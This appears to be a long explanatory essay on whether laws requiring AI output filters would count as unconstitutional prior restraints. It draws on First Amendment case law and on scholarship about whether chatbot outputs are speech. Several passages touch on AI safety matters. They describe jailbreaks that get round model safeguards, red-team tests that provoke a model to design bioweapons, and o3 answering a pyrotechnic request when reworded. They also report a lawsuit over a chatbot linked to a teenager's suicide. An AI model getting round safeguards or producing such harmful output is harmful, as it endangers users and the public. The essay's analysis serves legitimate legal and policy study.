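# Would government-mandated safety filters on AI outputs be an unconstitutional prior restraint?

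## What would a filter mandate require, and what is a prior restraint?

In American constitutional law, a prior restraint is an official order or licensing rule that forbids speech before it occurs. A judge who orders a newspaper not to print an article imposes one, and so does a city that bars cinemas from showing a film until its censor approves. Courts presume prior restraints invalid under the First Amendment, which protects "the freedom of speech" from government interference. They are more willing to allow penalties or damages imposed after the speech, following a trial.

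A filter mandate is a law that requires the developer of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to prevent the model from producing certain content. Developers already block some content. A mandated filter would act before the user had read anything, which makes it look like censorship in advance, but it would also resemble the safety rules that governments set for aircraft and medicines. The constitutional question depends heavily on which technique the law requires, because the techniques act at different moments and stop different things.

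### How developers filter now

A developer can try to keep unwanted content from reaching users in three ways: by training the model to decline certain requests, by placing a separate program between the model and the user, and by testing the finished system before releasing it.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, does it. The company sorts sensitive requests into categories such as illicit wrongdoing, erotic content and privacy, and writes a specification for each that separates safe answers from unsafe ones. It then shows a model a request together with the specification, records the model's reasoning and answer, and discards the unsafe answers. It removes the specification from the remaining examples and trains the new model on them, so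 that the model learns to apply the policy without being shown the text. Reinforcement learning then scores the model's own answers and strengthens the behaviour that scores well. After training, the model itself applies the policy to every request, and no employee reviews any of them.

Until recently, OpenAI trained its models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it outright. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge at a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, and refused when the wording hinted at bad intent. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, each answer in training receives a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product of the two. A dangerous answer therefore gets no reward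 however useful it is, while a general answer that omits the dangerous details can get a high one. In a controlled comparison that varied only the safety training, the new method produced safer answers to ambiguous requests and did about as well as the old one on openly malicious requests. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that also replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. A statute that required models to "refuse" certain requests could lock developers into a method they have begun to abandon.

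The company decides which answers its model may give, and it can change those rules when it likes. OpenAI's earlier policy on wrongdoing depended on whether the user seemed to want advice or instructions. Its newer policy depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, so the model may describe car thieves' methods in broad terms but may not give a working guide. Under a filter mandate, a legislature or an agency would set these rules.

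An output classifier is a separate program that checks a model's output and can block it before the user sees it. It acts later than refusal training, on a particular answer to a particular person. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on defences against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards), describes classifiers that assess each answer in the context of the conversation, because an attacker can make a harmful answer look harmless on its own. To save computing power, the system runs its more demanding check only on content that a lighter one has flagged. The paper also quotes OpenAI's description of a similar system whose first stage determines only whether the content concerns biology. All such programs sometimes block harmless answers, and the paper lists reducing these false positives further as future work.

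What a filter blocks depends partly on written rules and partly on the program's estimate of whether they apply. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) illustrates this division, although it screens users' requests instead of the model's answers. Its "constitution", written before any training data was generated, lists the harmful behaviour to block and the legitimate uses to preserve on the same topics, including journalism, victim support, and historical and legal discussion. People set these rules in general terms, and the classifier then applies them instantly to each request and can misjudge any one of those requests.

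Pre-deployment evaluation is testing what a model will say or do before it is released. One common form is red teaming, in which experts try to provoke the behaviour they fear. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an essay on a 2024 California bill that never became law, gives the example of testers who use inventive prompts to get a model to design a new biological weapon. A model that complies fails the test. The test itself blocks nothing, but the developer may respond to the result by retraining the model, adding safeguards or shelving it. Shelving restricts far more than a classifier does, because it withholds all the model's lawful answers along with the dangerous ones.

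Developers also set the passing standard here. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy define which capabilities count as high or critical risks. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of proposals to restrict dangerous AI, describes these policies as incomplete but ready templates for a law.

Companies do all three largely by choice, and as long as they do, the First Amendment has little bearing on them. If a company's AI refuses to answer a harmless chemistry question, the user may have reason to be annoyed but has no constitutional claim against the company. The legal question arises when the government requires the filter.

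### The First Amendment in outline

The First Amendment constrains government. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024), an overview written for members of Congress, counts federal, state and local laws as government action, along with the informal policies of public bodies and single acts such as a prosecution. It adds that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing other people's speech. Once a court finds government action, it considers whether the law regulates speech. Whether a model's output is anyone's speech is disputed, and the rules below matter for a filter mandate only to the extent that the output is speech.

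Most speech is protected, including speech that is offensive or mistaken. Government may ban only a few narrowly defined classes of speech, such as obscenity, incitement, fraud, defamation and true threats. *First Amendment 101* (2026), a primer from the American Civil Liberties Union, defines true threats as serious expressions of intent to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. A legislature cannot add a class simply because it finds some kind of speech harmful, and its power to regulate speech within the existing classes is also limited. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance against "fighting words", an unprotected class, because it covered only those that insulted people on grounds such as race or religion.

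If the speech is protected, courts next consider whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on chatbot answers about virology would be content-based, but an hourly limit on chatbot messages would be content-neutral because it would apply regardless of subject. Courts usually test content-based laws by strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Courts have accepted national security and the protection of children as compelling interests. Laws more often fail the least-restrictive-means requirement, because the government could have reached its goal while restricting less speech.

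Content-neutral laws usually face intermediate scrutiny, under which the law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than needed. The standard example is a city rule on the volume of music at a park bandshell. The government need not show that it chose the least restrictive rule possible, but when it regulates the time, place or manner of speech, it must leave people other adequate ways to communicate.

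The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes it harder for legislators to avoid both tests by calling a filter mandate a product safety rule. Colorado had forbidden licensed counsellors to attempt to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who used only conversation, sued, and the state argued that it was regulating treatment, which is conduct. Eight of the nine justices sided with Chiles. They held that the state could not turn her speech into conduct by renaming it, and that the lower courts had applied too lenient a test. The decision bears on AI only by analogy, since the Court was protecting a human being's spoken words. But it does mean that a court will look at what a law does in the case before it and give little weight to the law's label.

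### Prior restraint and later punishment

The term "prior restraint" means something narrower than a rule that exists before the speech. Any law that punishes speech also discourages it beforehand, but lawyers do not call a statute against threats a prior restraint. The usual definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Alexander v. United States* (1993).

Ferris Alexander owned more than a dozen shops and theatres that dealt in sexually explicit material. A jury convicted him of obscenity and racketeering offences based on four magazines and three videotapes. The trial court sentenced him to six years in prison, fined him $100,000 and ordered him to forfeit his businesses and almost $9 million. Alexander argued that the forfeiture was a prior restraint. It had closed down his trade in books and films, almost none of which a court had found obscene, and he said that in practice it silenced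 him as completely as an injunction would have.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for five justices, rejected the argument. Borrowing from a legal treatise, he defined prior restraints as "administrative and judicial orders forbidding certain communications when issued in advance" of them. The classic examples are court orders that actually forbid speech, such as the one in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which a state court permanently barred a newspaper publisher from putting out any future "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" publication. The order against Alexander did not forbid him to sell any book or film, or require him to get approval before selling one. He could open a new shop the next day if he paid for it with money unconnected to his crimes.

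Rehnquist also relied on *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which New York had closed a bookshop because people were using it for prostitution. The closure was not a prior restraint either, because the booksellers could trade elsewhere and because it did not rest on "an advance determination that the distribution of particular materials is prohibited". That phrase is useful for AI because it focuses the analysis on whether someone has judged particular material unlawful, and stopped it, before it reached its audience.

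The majority considered the line between restraint and punishment critical, rejecting Alexander's claim that it was meaningless. It reasoned that the Constitution gives greater protection against prior restraints than against later punishments, and that Alexander's definition was too broad to tell them apart. Under the majority's approach, legal form matters more than practical effect. A brief injunction against speech is a prior restraint and a ruinous penalty is not, even though the penalty can do more to silence the speaker.

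The Congressional Research Service, following the Court, says that a measure meeting the definition carries a "heavy presumption" of invalidity. A court can still uphold the measure, and in deciding may apply strict scrutiny or look for procedural safeguards, such as a requirement that the government promptly go to court and prove the restraint constitutional. Prior restraint law covers licensing schemes, which forbid speech until an official approves it, as well as injunctions.

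Classifying a filter mandate as a prior restraint matters most where the speech is unprotected, because content-based limits on protected speech already face strict scrutiny. Government may punish the sale of an obscene film, but it may not stop films in advance on suspicion that they are obscene. In *Vance v. Universal Amusement* (1980), the Court struck down a Texas statute that let judges indefinitely bar a cinema from showing films not yet found obscene, on proof that it had shown obscene ones in the past. A filter mandate aimed at wholly unprotected material could fail for the same reason if it counted as a prior restraint. A mandate that is not a prior restraint must still satisfy the ordinary tests for content-based laws, and a challenger can still argue that it is too vague or restricts too much protected speech.

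### A sample statute

An invented law makes these distinctions easier to apply. Suppose that Congress or a state legislature passes a statute with four clauses, binding on any company that offers a general-purpose AI model to the public:

1. The developer must train the model to refuse requests for covered content.
2. The developer must run an output classifier that blocks covered content before the user sees it.
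3. The developer must test the model for its readiness to produce covered content, and may not release it until a government agency has approved the results.
4. The developer must pay penalties or damages, following a trial, if covered content from its model causes harm. This clause imposes no duty to filter, test or seek approval.

Covered content means (a) practical help in making biological or chemical weapons, (b) sexual images of real people made without their consent, and (c) "harmful misinformation".

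Each category names a subject or a message, so the whole statute, including clause 4, is content-based on its face. The categories differ in how much protected speech they cover. Mark and Scher treat weapons instructions as speech and would apply strict scrutiny to a rule against them. The Lawfare essay places them almost certainly among the kinds of dangerous speech that the Court has long let governments restrict, such as speech integral to a crime or speech that materially assists foreign terrorists. The terrorism example supports the essay's view less than it suggests, because in *Chiles* the Court described its leading case on aid to terrorist groups as one that demanded strict scrutiny. The restriction in that case survived strict scrutiny and was not exempt from it. Category (b) only partly overlaps with obscenity, since an image can be nonconsensual without being legally obscene.

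Category (c) has the weakest legal basis. Fraud and defamation are unprotected, but falsity alone does not make a statement unprotected, and Mark and Scher point out that the Supreme Court has never endorsed a general rule that false statements lack protection. The word "harmful" is also vague, so developers would have little guidance about what to block, and officials would have considerable discretion to decide which opinions count as harmful.

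The clauses fit the definition in *Alexander* to different degrees. Clause 4 is later punishment, because nobody stops the output and a court must find harm before the developer pays. Clause 3 comes closest to a licensing scheme, because a developer that releases its model without approval breaks the law even if the model never produces covered content. Clauses 1 and 2 are harder to place. No judge or agency issues an order against a particular communication, and no official reads one, which counts against calling them prior restraints. Yet under clause 2, a program required by the state determines in advance that particular material is covered and blocks it, although no court has found that material unlawful. Clause 1 moves the same decision earlier, into the model's training, so the forbidden answer may never exist in a form that anyone could review.

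## Are a model's outputs protected speech?

Prior restraint law applies only to communication. If a chatbot's answers are not speech in the constitutional sense, a court could review the sample statute much as it would review a rule about car brakes. If they are speech, the heavy presumption against prior restraints may apply. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that the output of large general-purpose models is almost never speech. But they concede that if it were, a licensing rule for models, or a ban on telling users how to build a bomb, might count as a prior restraint.

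Developers may be speaking through a model's output, and users may have a right to read it or to write with it, so neither side needs to claim that the model has rights of its own. In 1983 a federal appeals court remarked, in a case about a talking cat named Blackie, that the cat was not a "person" under the Bill of Rights. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes how a plaintiff later cited the cat case against a chatbot developer, arguing that there can be no speech without a person as speaker. Some scholars defend a middle position, in which outputs get some protection but less than speech does.

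### The developer as speaker

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, give three grounds for protection, the first of which is the developer's own speech. A company chooses what text to train a model on and which answers to reward, and those choices influence what the model produces. Volokh and colleagues compare the company to a publisher who founds a newspaper to report events reliably. But they acknowledge that a firm's hiring and budget decisions also influence its speech, and presumably the First Amendment does not protect all of those decisions. They also note that a model generates text that no one at the company wrote, saw or could have predicted. They conclude that the question may be hard, and that users' rights may make it unnecessary to answer.

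The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) strengthened the developer's claim. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts, and NetChoice, a trade association, sued. The majority treated Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage as expressive products, comparable to a newspaper's opinion page or a parade. Users wrote the posts, but the companies decided which to show, using their own detailed standards. Facebook had removed more than 25 million pieces of "hate speech content" in one quarter of 2021. Although the platforms let nearly everything through, the Court thought that excluding a few categories of posts was as much an editorial choice as including only a few.

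That is close to what a chatbot developer does. OpenAI, for instance, lets its models discuss almost anything except what its written specifications rule out. But the Court did not rule on feeds whose algorithms respond solely to what each user does online, without any independent content standards. A chatbot fits neither category exactly, because its answers depend heavily on the user's prompt but the developer's rules shape them for every user.

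Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but doubted that its reasoning would cover every use of AI. If people at a platform decide to remove posts promoting a particular candidate and create an algorithm to find them, she wrote, the First Amendment protects that decision, even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She asked, without answering, whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and leave a large language model to determine what is hateful. She warned that technology may weaken the connection between the removal of a post and the human right to decide which ideas deserve expression.

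Developers' filters fall at different points between her two examples. The specifications that OpenAI's staff write for refusal training resemble the first, and a classifier left to determine what counts as harmful resembles the second. A model's answers are even further from any human decision. A developer challenging a filter mandate would therefore do better to argue that the law overrides its written policy on what to exclude than to argue that each blocked answer is the developer's own message.

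In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026), a lawyer then at the think tank TechFreedom, argues for strong protection. He thinks that as long as people made some choices along the way, a court should ask only whether the end product is expressive, not look for a human choice behind each output. He points out that Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, and that no librarian knows every view in a large collection, yet nobody doubts that the First Amendment protects paintings and libraries. He also notes that when Google's Gemini produced images of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024, the public blamed Google, and Google changed the system.

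The Gemini episode is good evidence that a developer controls the general character of its model's output, but weaker evidence that the developer controls a single answer it neither foresaw nor wanted. Weapons instructions, category (a) of the sample statute, are usually answers of that kind, since the leading developers already try to stop their models from giving them.

### The user as reader and writer

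Volokh and colleagues put most weight on the user's right to listen. The leading case is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Corliss Lamont wanted a copy of *Peking Review*, a magazine from China. Federal law let the post office withhold it as communist political propaganda until he returned a postcard confirming that he wanted it. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement, relying on the addressee's rights. Justice William Brennan, writing separately, thought it unclear whether the First Amendment protected a foreign government's propaganda, but concluded that the recipients' right to receive it was enough to decide the case.

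The burden on Lamont was small, since he could have had his magazine by mailing a card. A mandatory output classifier would give the user no such option. Volokh and colleagues add that Americans have a protected interest in reading Aristotle, even though dead authors, like AI programs, may have no constitutional rights. They imagine a state law restricting AI output that criticises the government or discusses abortion or climate change. Such a law would keep users from arguments they might find persuasive, whether or not the program that wrote them has anything to express.

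A regulator could reply that users have a right only to whatever a lawfully built model produces. Barthold answers with *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance used to convict a bookseller for possessing an obscene book. The Court reasoned that a seller who must answer for the content of every book will stock fewer lawful books, leaving the public with less to read. By the same reasoning, a rule that presses a developer to censor its model also restricts the model's readers. Barthold also rejects the argument that a chatbot is open to safety regulation because it is a product. Barthold responds that books and films are products too, and that producing speech is a chatbot's whole function, whereas a coffee maker's clock is incidental to making coffee.

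The third ground is the user's right to speak. People use models to draft, edit and research what they later publish. Volokh and colleagues compare this with filming the police in public, which several federal appeals courts have protected. The person filming is not speaking, but the recording supplies material for later speech. They also note that "the press" in the First Amendment refers to a technology that makes speech easier.

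### The case against protection

In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), Salib argues that protected speech requires a communication from someone with First Amendment rights, and that a model's output is not such a communication. He contrasts ChatGPT with the video game *Papers, Please*, in which the player works as a border agent for a totalitarian state. The game's creators used software to convey their own thoughts about evil, whereas the makers of ChatGPT wanted a system that could "say" almost anything, including things they had never considered or would reject. Salib gives the example of asking a model for its favourite number, which has infinitely many possible answers, most of which its programmers would disagree with. Even developers who wanted to express themselves through a model would struggle, because they don't write its learned code and can't predict its answer to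 a new prompt.

Salib thinks that users have no better claim than developers to be the speaker, because they prompt a model to get something they had not thought of. He compares the developer to a parent, who does not speak a child's words, and the user to a person who asks someone else a question and hears the answer. Corporate ownership does not change this, because a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people who make it up.

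Salib thinks AI outputs still get some First Amendment protection. He groups them with things that are useful for speech, such as listening, loudspeakers and theatres, which get weaker protection than speech itself. Courts review restrictions on these under intermediate scrutiny or something milder. The lower standard matters for safety laws because developers cannot control models precisely. A rule meant to stop instructions for the nerve agent VX may also have to cover tear gas and rat poison, as a margin for error. Salib fears that strict scrutiny would not allow that margin.

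Atkinson and colleagues go further, arguing that speech requires intention, which in turn requires sentience and self-awareness. A black armband is speech when someone wears it to protest against a war, but a scrap of black cloth on a factory floor is not. In their view, a model predicts likely words without meaning anything by them, and its developer intends no particular message. Google, for example, tells users of one Gemini product that its suggestions do not represent the company's views. Source code, which courts have treated as speech, differs because programmers intend what it conveys.

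On this view, users have little or no right to receive the output, because there is no speech for them to hear. The argument covers only large general-purpose models, and its proponents accept that some protection may attach when a developer directs a model towards a distinct output. Volokh and colleagues likewise think a model is a strong candidate for protection if a small group has carefully tuned it to the group's own opinions. The disagreement is over general-purpose systems, which are the ones the sample statute covers.

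### How far each argument reaches

The listener argument can seem to protect too much. Atkinson and colleagues point out that smoke detectors and doorbells also inform people, and that someone may find a profound message in the shape of a rock in a park. If the First Amendment covered every informative signal, a city might have to defend itself in court before moving the rock. Barthold's version is open to this objection because he holds that only the information's effect on the reader matters, not its source. Volokh and colleagues refer more narrowly to "meaningful communication", and a smoke alarm provides little, if any, of that.

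The government's reason for acting may provide a better limit on listeners' rights. A city that moves a rock to widen a path isn't trying to control what people learn from the rock, and a rule on the loudness of smoke alarms keeps no one from an idea. A filter mandate, however, blocks text because of what it would tell the reader. Listeners can have a right against that kind of law without having a right to every signal.

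*Lamont* is a good answer to anyone who would deny listeners protection because the speaker has no rights. It is a weaker answer to Atkinson and colleagues, who say that a model's outputs have no speaker at all. People wrote *Peking Review* and meant something by it, as Aristotle did by his works, even if they had no constitutional rights. Barthold acknowledges that humans were behind the propaganda in *Lamont*. Atkinson and colleagues add that no binding American precedent protects anything created without a human's significant, intentional involvement.

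Their intention argument runs into difficulty with ordinary writing. In July 2026 a reader asked the Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* column whether using AI to draft a story would leave the work unprotected. The columnist replied that without concrete precedent the answer depends mostly on whom you ask. Suppose a campaigner asks a chatbot for an essay against a new tax, cuts half of it, corrects the rest and publishes it under her own name. The essay is her speech even under an intention test, because she has adopted the words and means them. The intention argument removes protection only from the earlier step, when the model generates the draft. Atkinson and colleagues call the link between a user's prompt and the resulting text "tenuous".

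A filter acts at that earlier step. If drafts had no protection at all, the government could forbid models to write against the tax, and the campaigner would have to write her essay unaided. The Supreme Court has been wary of burdens on the materials of speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), it struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that publishers used. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, in a post on the court brief it filed with the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that without protection for outputs the government could ban chatbots that criticise the administration. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes a similar fear, that a state could let chatbots recognise only two genders. The argument that outputs are unprotected because models lack intentions would permit such laws,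 so it needs some further limit.

Salib's middle position would supply a limit, but it may not lead to the lenient review he expects. He says courts tolerate rules on tools more than rules on speech because rules on speech single out ideas and leave no other way to express them. A noise limit, by contrast, still lets a punk band play in the daytime. A filter mandate leaves other channels open, because a user whom the chatbot refuses can go to a library, but it also singles out subjects for suppression, which is the first of his two concerns.

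The listener cases do not settle how strict the review should be. In *Lamont*, the Court struck down a trivial burden. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), it recognised that American academics had a First Amendment right to receive a Belgian Marxist's ideas, but let the government keep him out of the country. Barthold counts *Mandel* as a draw.

Some parts of the sample statute would fail even intermediate scrutiny. In *Moody*, the Court assumed that this milder test applied to the Texas law and found that the law failed it. The test requires a government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, but Texas wanted to correct the balance of opinion on the platforms. A ban on "harmful misinformation" would face a similar problem because it aims to change what people read and believe. A ban on help with biological weapons is more likely to survive because the government can say its aim is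 to prevent attacks.

### What the courts have decided

The first federal ruling on chatbot output came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, took his own life after months of chatting with a companion chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother sued the developer and Google in federal court in Florida, alleging negligence and a defective product, among other claims. The developer asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the First Amendment barred every claim.

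On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller assert the rights of young men whom a state had barred from buying beer. But the company also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and she was "not prepared to hold" that it was at such an early stage. In her view, the company had compared its chatbot with video games and social media but had not explained how the chatbot's output was expressive in the same way. Drawing on Barrett's questions in *Moody*, she thought the output seemed, for the moment, closer to the work of an AI left to make its own judgments than to a human choice carried out by software.

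Conway declined to rule that outputs are speech before any evidence was in, but she did not hold that they are not speech. Most of the claims went forward. *The Listener’s First Amendment*, a law review article, notes the odd result that the company could assert a right to receive speech even though the court would not yet call the outputs speech. Conway also ruled that the app was a product under Florida law for claims about defects in its design, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

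Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, writes that the court "punted". FIRE, a free-speech group, explains in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a federal judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties later settled, and the case ended without a definitive answer. The suit also sought damages for harm already done, so it is closer to clause 4 of the sample statute than to a filter mandate.

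*Garcia* is a federal trial court ruling, so it may persuade other judges but does not bind them. *Lamont* and *Moody* are Supreme Court decisions, which bind every American court on the meaning of the First Amendment, but neither concerned text that a machine had composed. Barthold concedes that the Court did not strictly need to discuss feeds in *Moody*. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the full range of the laws' applications. A majority did join that discussion, however, and meant it to guide those courts. Barrett's concurrence, which Conway relied on, is not binding.

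Other rulings help only indirectly. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?*, a law firm's note, contrasts *Garcia* with a ruling in which a Georgia state court suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech. Federal courts and other states' courts need not follow the Georgia ruling. Barthold criticises two other 2025 decisions, both about social media, for relying on Barrett's questions. They are *NetChoice v. Bonta*, from the federal appeals court for the western states, and *Jackson v. TikTok*, from a North Carolina trial court. *NetChoice* binds federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, but a judge there could still distinguish a chatbot's answers from a social media feed.

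In August 2026 a federal trial court in San Jose refused to dismiss claims against several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticises the ruling for protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. The ruling does not bind other courts and did not decide whether model outputs are speech. If a judge applied the same distinction to chatbots and treated an answer like a recommendation, developers might have a strong defence against laws that forbid filters but a weak one against laws that require them.

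Courts had given no definitive guidance on model outputs as of July 2026, according to a Columbia Journalism Review column. The column noted that OpenAI was already claiming speech rights for its chatbot in a suit over a university mass shooting, then in its early stages. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (October 2026) reports that a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State University is disputing OpenAI's First Amendment defence in federal court. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. The question could also arise in a challenge by xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, to Minnesota's law against "nudification" tools, which Masnick and Gellis covered in *strict scrutiny* in July. A trial court's decision in either case would not bind other judges, but an appeal could produce a precedent that trial courts in the region would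 have to follow.

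## When may a court forbid speech in advance?

An American court may almost never forbid speech before it has decided, after a full hearing, that the speech is unlawful. It has more freedom after that decision, or when its order responds to conduct and restricts speech only as a side effect. Judges developed these rules mainly in disputes over newspapers, books and protests. The rules became relevant to AI in 2026, when Florida and a coalition of nonprofits each asked a judge to stop companies from developing new models.

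### Why advance restraint counts as worse

The distinction between restraint and punishment is older than the First Amendment. Until 1695, English printers needed a licence to publish. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765–69) shaped early American legal thinking, wrote that the liberty of the press consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications". He thought a licensing system made one man the judge of every disputed point in learning, religion and government, but he accepted that courts could punish a printer afterwards. Modern courts also protect much speech from later punishment, so the special rule against advance restraint needs a better justification than Blackstone's.

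Thomas Emerson, a Yale law professor, gave practical reasons in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint* (1955) for treating advance censorship as worse than later punishment. A censor reviews everything, while a prosecutor pursues only the few publications that seem worth a trial. The censor can suppress a work simply by refusing approval, without a jury and often out of public view. Delay can ruin the value of news even if the censor eventually approves it. Emerson also pointed out that a person hired to find objectionable material has a professional interest in finding some.

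Most of these reasons apply better to a licensing board than to a judge, who hears both sides in open court and isn't employed to censor. Vincent Blasi addressed this difficulty in *Toward a Theory of Prior Restraint* (1981) by looking for what licences and injunctions have in common. Both require someone to judge speech in the abstract, before it has reached an audience, when its harms are still uncertain. Officials are likely to overuse both. Both also treat speaking as an abnormally hazardous activity that needs clearance first, a premise Blasi thought had no place in a free society.

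In *Rethinking Prior Restraint* (1983), John Jeffries accepted that licensing by administrators deserves special hostility but argued that injunctions do not. An injunction bars named parties from specified conduct, while a criminal statute applies to everyone, often in vague terms, and may deter far more people from speaking. If the Constitution protects the speech, the government may neither enjoin nor punish it, so Jeffries thought courts should focus on whether the speech is protected and drop the label "prior restraint". In *Alexander*, a ruinous forfeiture escaped the presumption against prior restraints because of its legal form, which lends his argument some support.

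Unlike a person charged under a criminal statute, a person who disobeys an injunction generally cannot defend themselves by arguing that it was unconstitutional. *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) is an example. In April 1963 the city of Birmingham, Alabama, obtained an order forbidding civil rights leaders to march without a permit. The judge issued it without hearing from them. Martin Luther King Jr., Wyatt Tee Walker and others marched anyway on Good Friday and Easter Sunday, and an Alabama court sentenced eight ministers to five days in jail for contempt. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. It acknowledged serious doubts about the city's permit law, but held that the ministers should have asked a court to lift the order before they disobeyed it.

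Two years later, in *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), the Court reversed the conviction of one of the eight ministers for the same march. This time he was charged with breaking the permit law itself, so he could defend himself by showing that the law was unconstitutional. Lawyers call the rule in *Walker* the collateral bar rule. It has exceptions, chiefly for transparently invalid orders and orders from courts without jurisdiction, but a speaker who wrongly relies on an exception can be jailed.

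The collateral bar rule is the best reason for treating injunctions as worse than statutes, but a state could remove the problem by abandoning the rule, as California has. Its supreme court held in *In re Berry* (1968) that people may disobey an unconstitutional order and raise its invalidity as a defence. Florida's courts generally require people to obey an order until a court sets it aside. One of the two requests against AI companies is in a Florida court and the other is in a California court.

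### The injunction cases

*Near v. Minnesota* (1931) concerned *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis scandal sheet. In 1927 its publishers, Jay Near and Howard Guilford, accused the police chief and other officials of letting gangsters run the city's gambling and bootlegging. Much of the paper was antisemitic abuse. A judge shut it down under a state law that allowed courts to close defamatory newspapers as public nuisances. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes judged the law by its effect. Near could publish again only if he satisfied a judge that the new paper would be acceptable, which Hughes considered the essence of censorship. The officials could still sue for libel.

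Hughes allowed for exceptions, and his best-known example was a wartime newspaper that printed the sailing dates of troopships. The government relied on similar reasoning forty years later in *New York Times v. United States* (1971). The *Times* had begun to publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam, and the government obtained temporary orders that stopped first the *Times* and then the *Washington Post* from publishing more. About two weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court held only that the government had not met its heavy burden, and each of the nine justices wrote separately. Justice Potter Stewart's opinion has been the most influential. He would have allowed an injunction only if disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.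 Justice Byron White agreed with Stewart, but suggested that the government might still be able to prosecute the newspapers afterwards.

Only one well-known decision has found that a threat met this standard. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had written from unclassified sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Wisconsin, accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He granted a preliminary injunction because he considered wrongly infringing the magazine's rights a less serious error than wrongly allowing publication, which might lead to nuclear war. About six months later, a Wisconsin newspaper published similar information, and the government dropped the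 case before any appeals court had ruled on the injunction.

*Progressive* is the closest precedent for category (a) of the sample statute, practical help in making biological or chemical weapons. Its authority is limited because it is a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. Warren also had a federal statute that expressly authorised injunctions against disclosing nuclear secrets, and a particular article to examine, with expert evidence about its contents. A judge asked to restrain a model's future answers would have no text to examine.

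The Supreme Court set out its most usable test in *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976). After the murder of six members of a family in a town of about 850 people, a judge barred the press from reporting the suspect's confessions until the court had chosen a jury. All nine justices voted against the order. Chief Justice Warren Burger considered three things:

1. how much pretrial publicity there would be, and how harmful;
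2. whether other measures, such as moving the trial or questioning jurors carefully, could limit the harm;
3. whether the order would actually work.

The trial judge had reason to expect heavy publicity, but he had not shown that milder measures would fail. Burger also doubted that the order would work, because it could not stop rumours in a small town and might not bind news organisations elsewhere.

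The Court has been more willing to allow restraints when a judge has already found the speech unlawful. In *Kingsley Books v. Brown* (1957), New York City sought an injunction against shops selling booklets called *Nights of Horror*. State law entitled the sellers to a trial within a day after the parties stated their cases, and to a decision within two days after the trial ended. The trial judge found the booklets obscene, banned further sales and ordered them destroyed, but refused to ban later volumes he had not seen. The Supreme Court upheld the order 5–4. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the phrase "prior restraint" was "not a self-wielding sword". He distinguished *Near* because the Minnesota order had covered future issues that no court had judged.

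The Court extended this reasoning to an agency's order in *Pittsburgh Press v. Pittsburgh Commission on Human Relations* (1973). A newspaper printed job advertisements under headings such as "Male Interest" and "Female Interest", and the city's human relations commission ordered it to stop. The Court upheld the order, again by five to four, because the headings helped employers to discriminate illegally. Justice Lewis Powell explained that the special danger of a prior restraint is the suppression of speech "before an adequate determination that it is unprotected". The order did not pose that danger because the newspaper had used the headings repeatedly, so nobody had to guess what it would print, and the order had not taken effect while the courts reviewed it.

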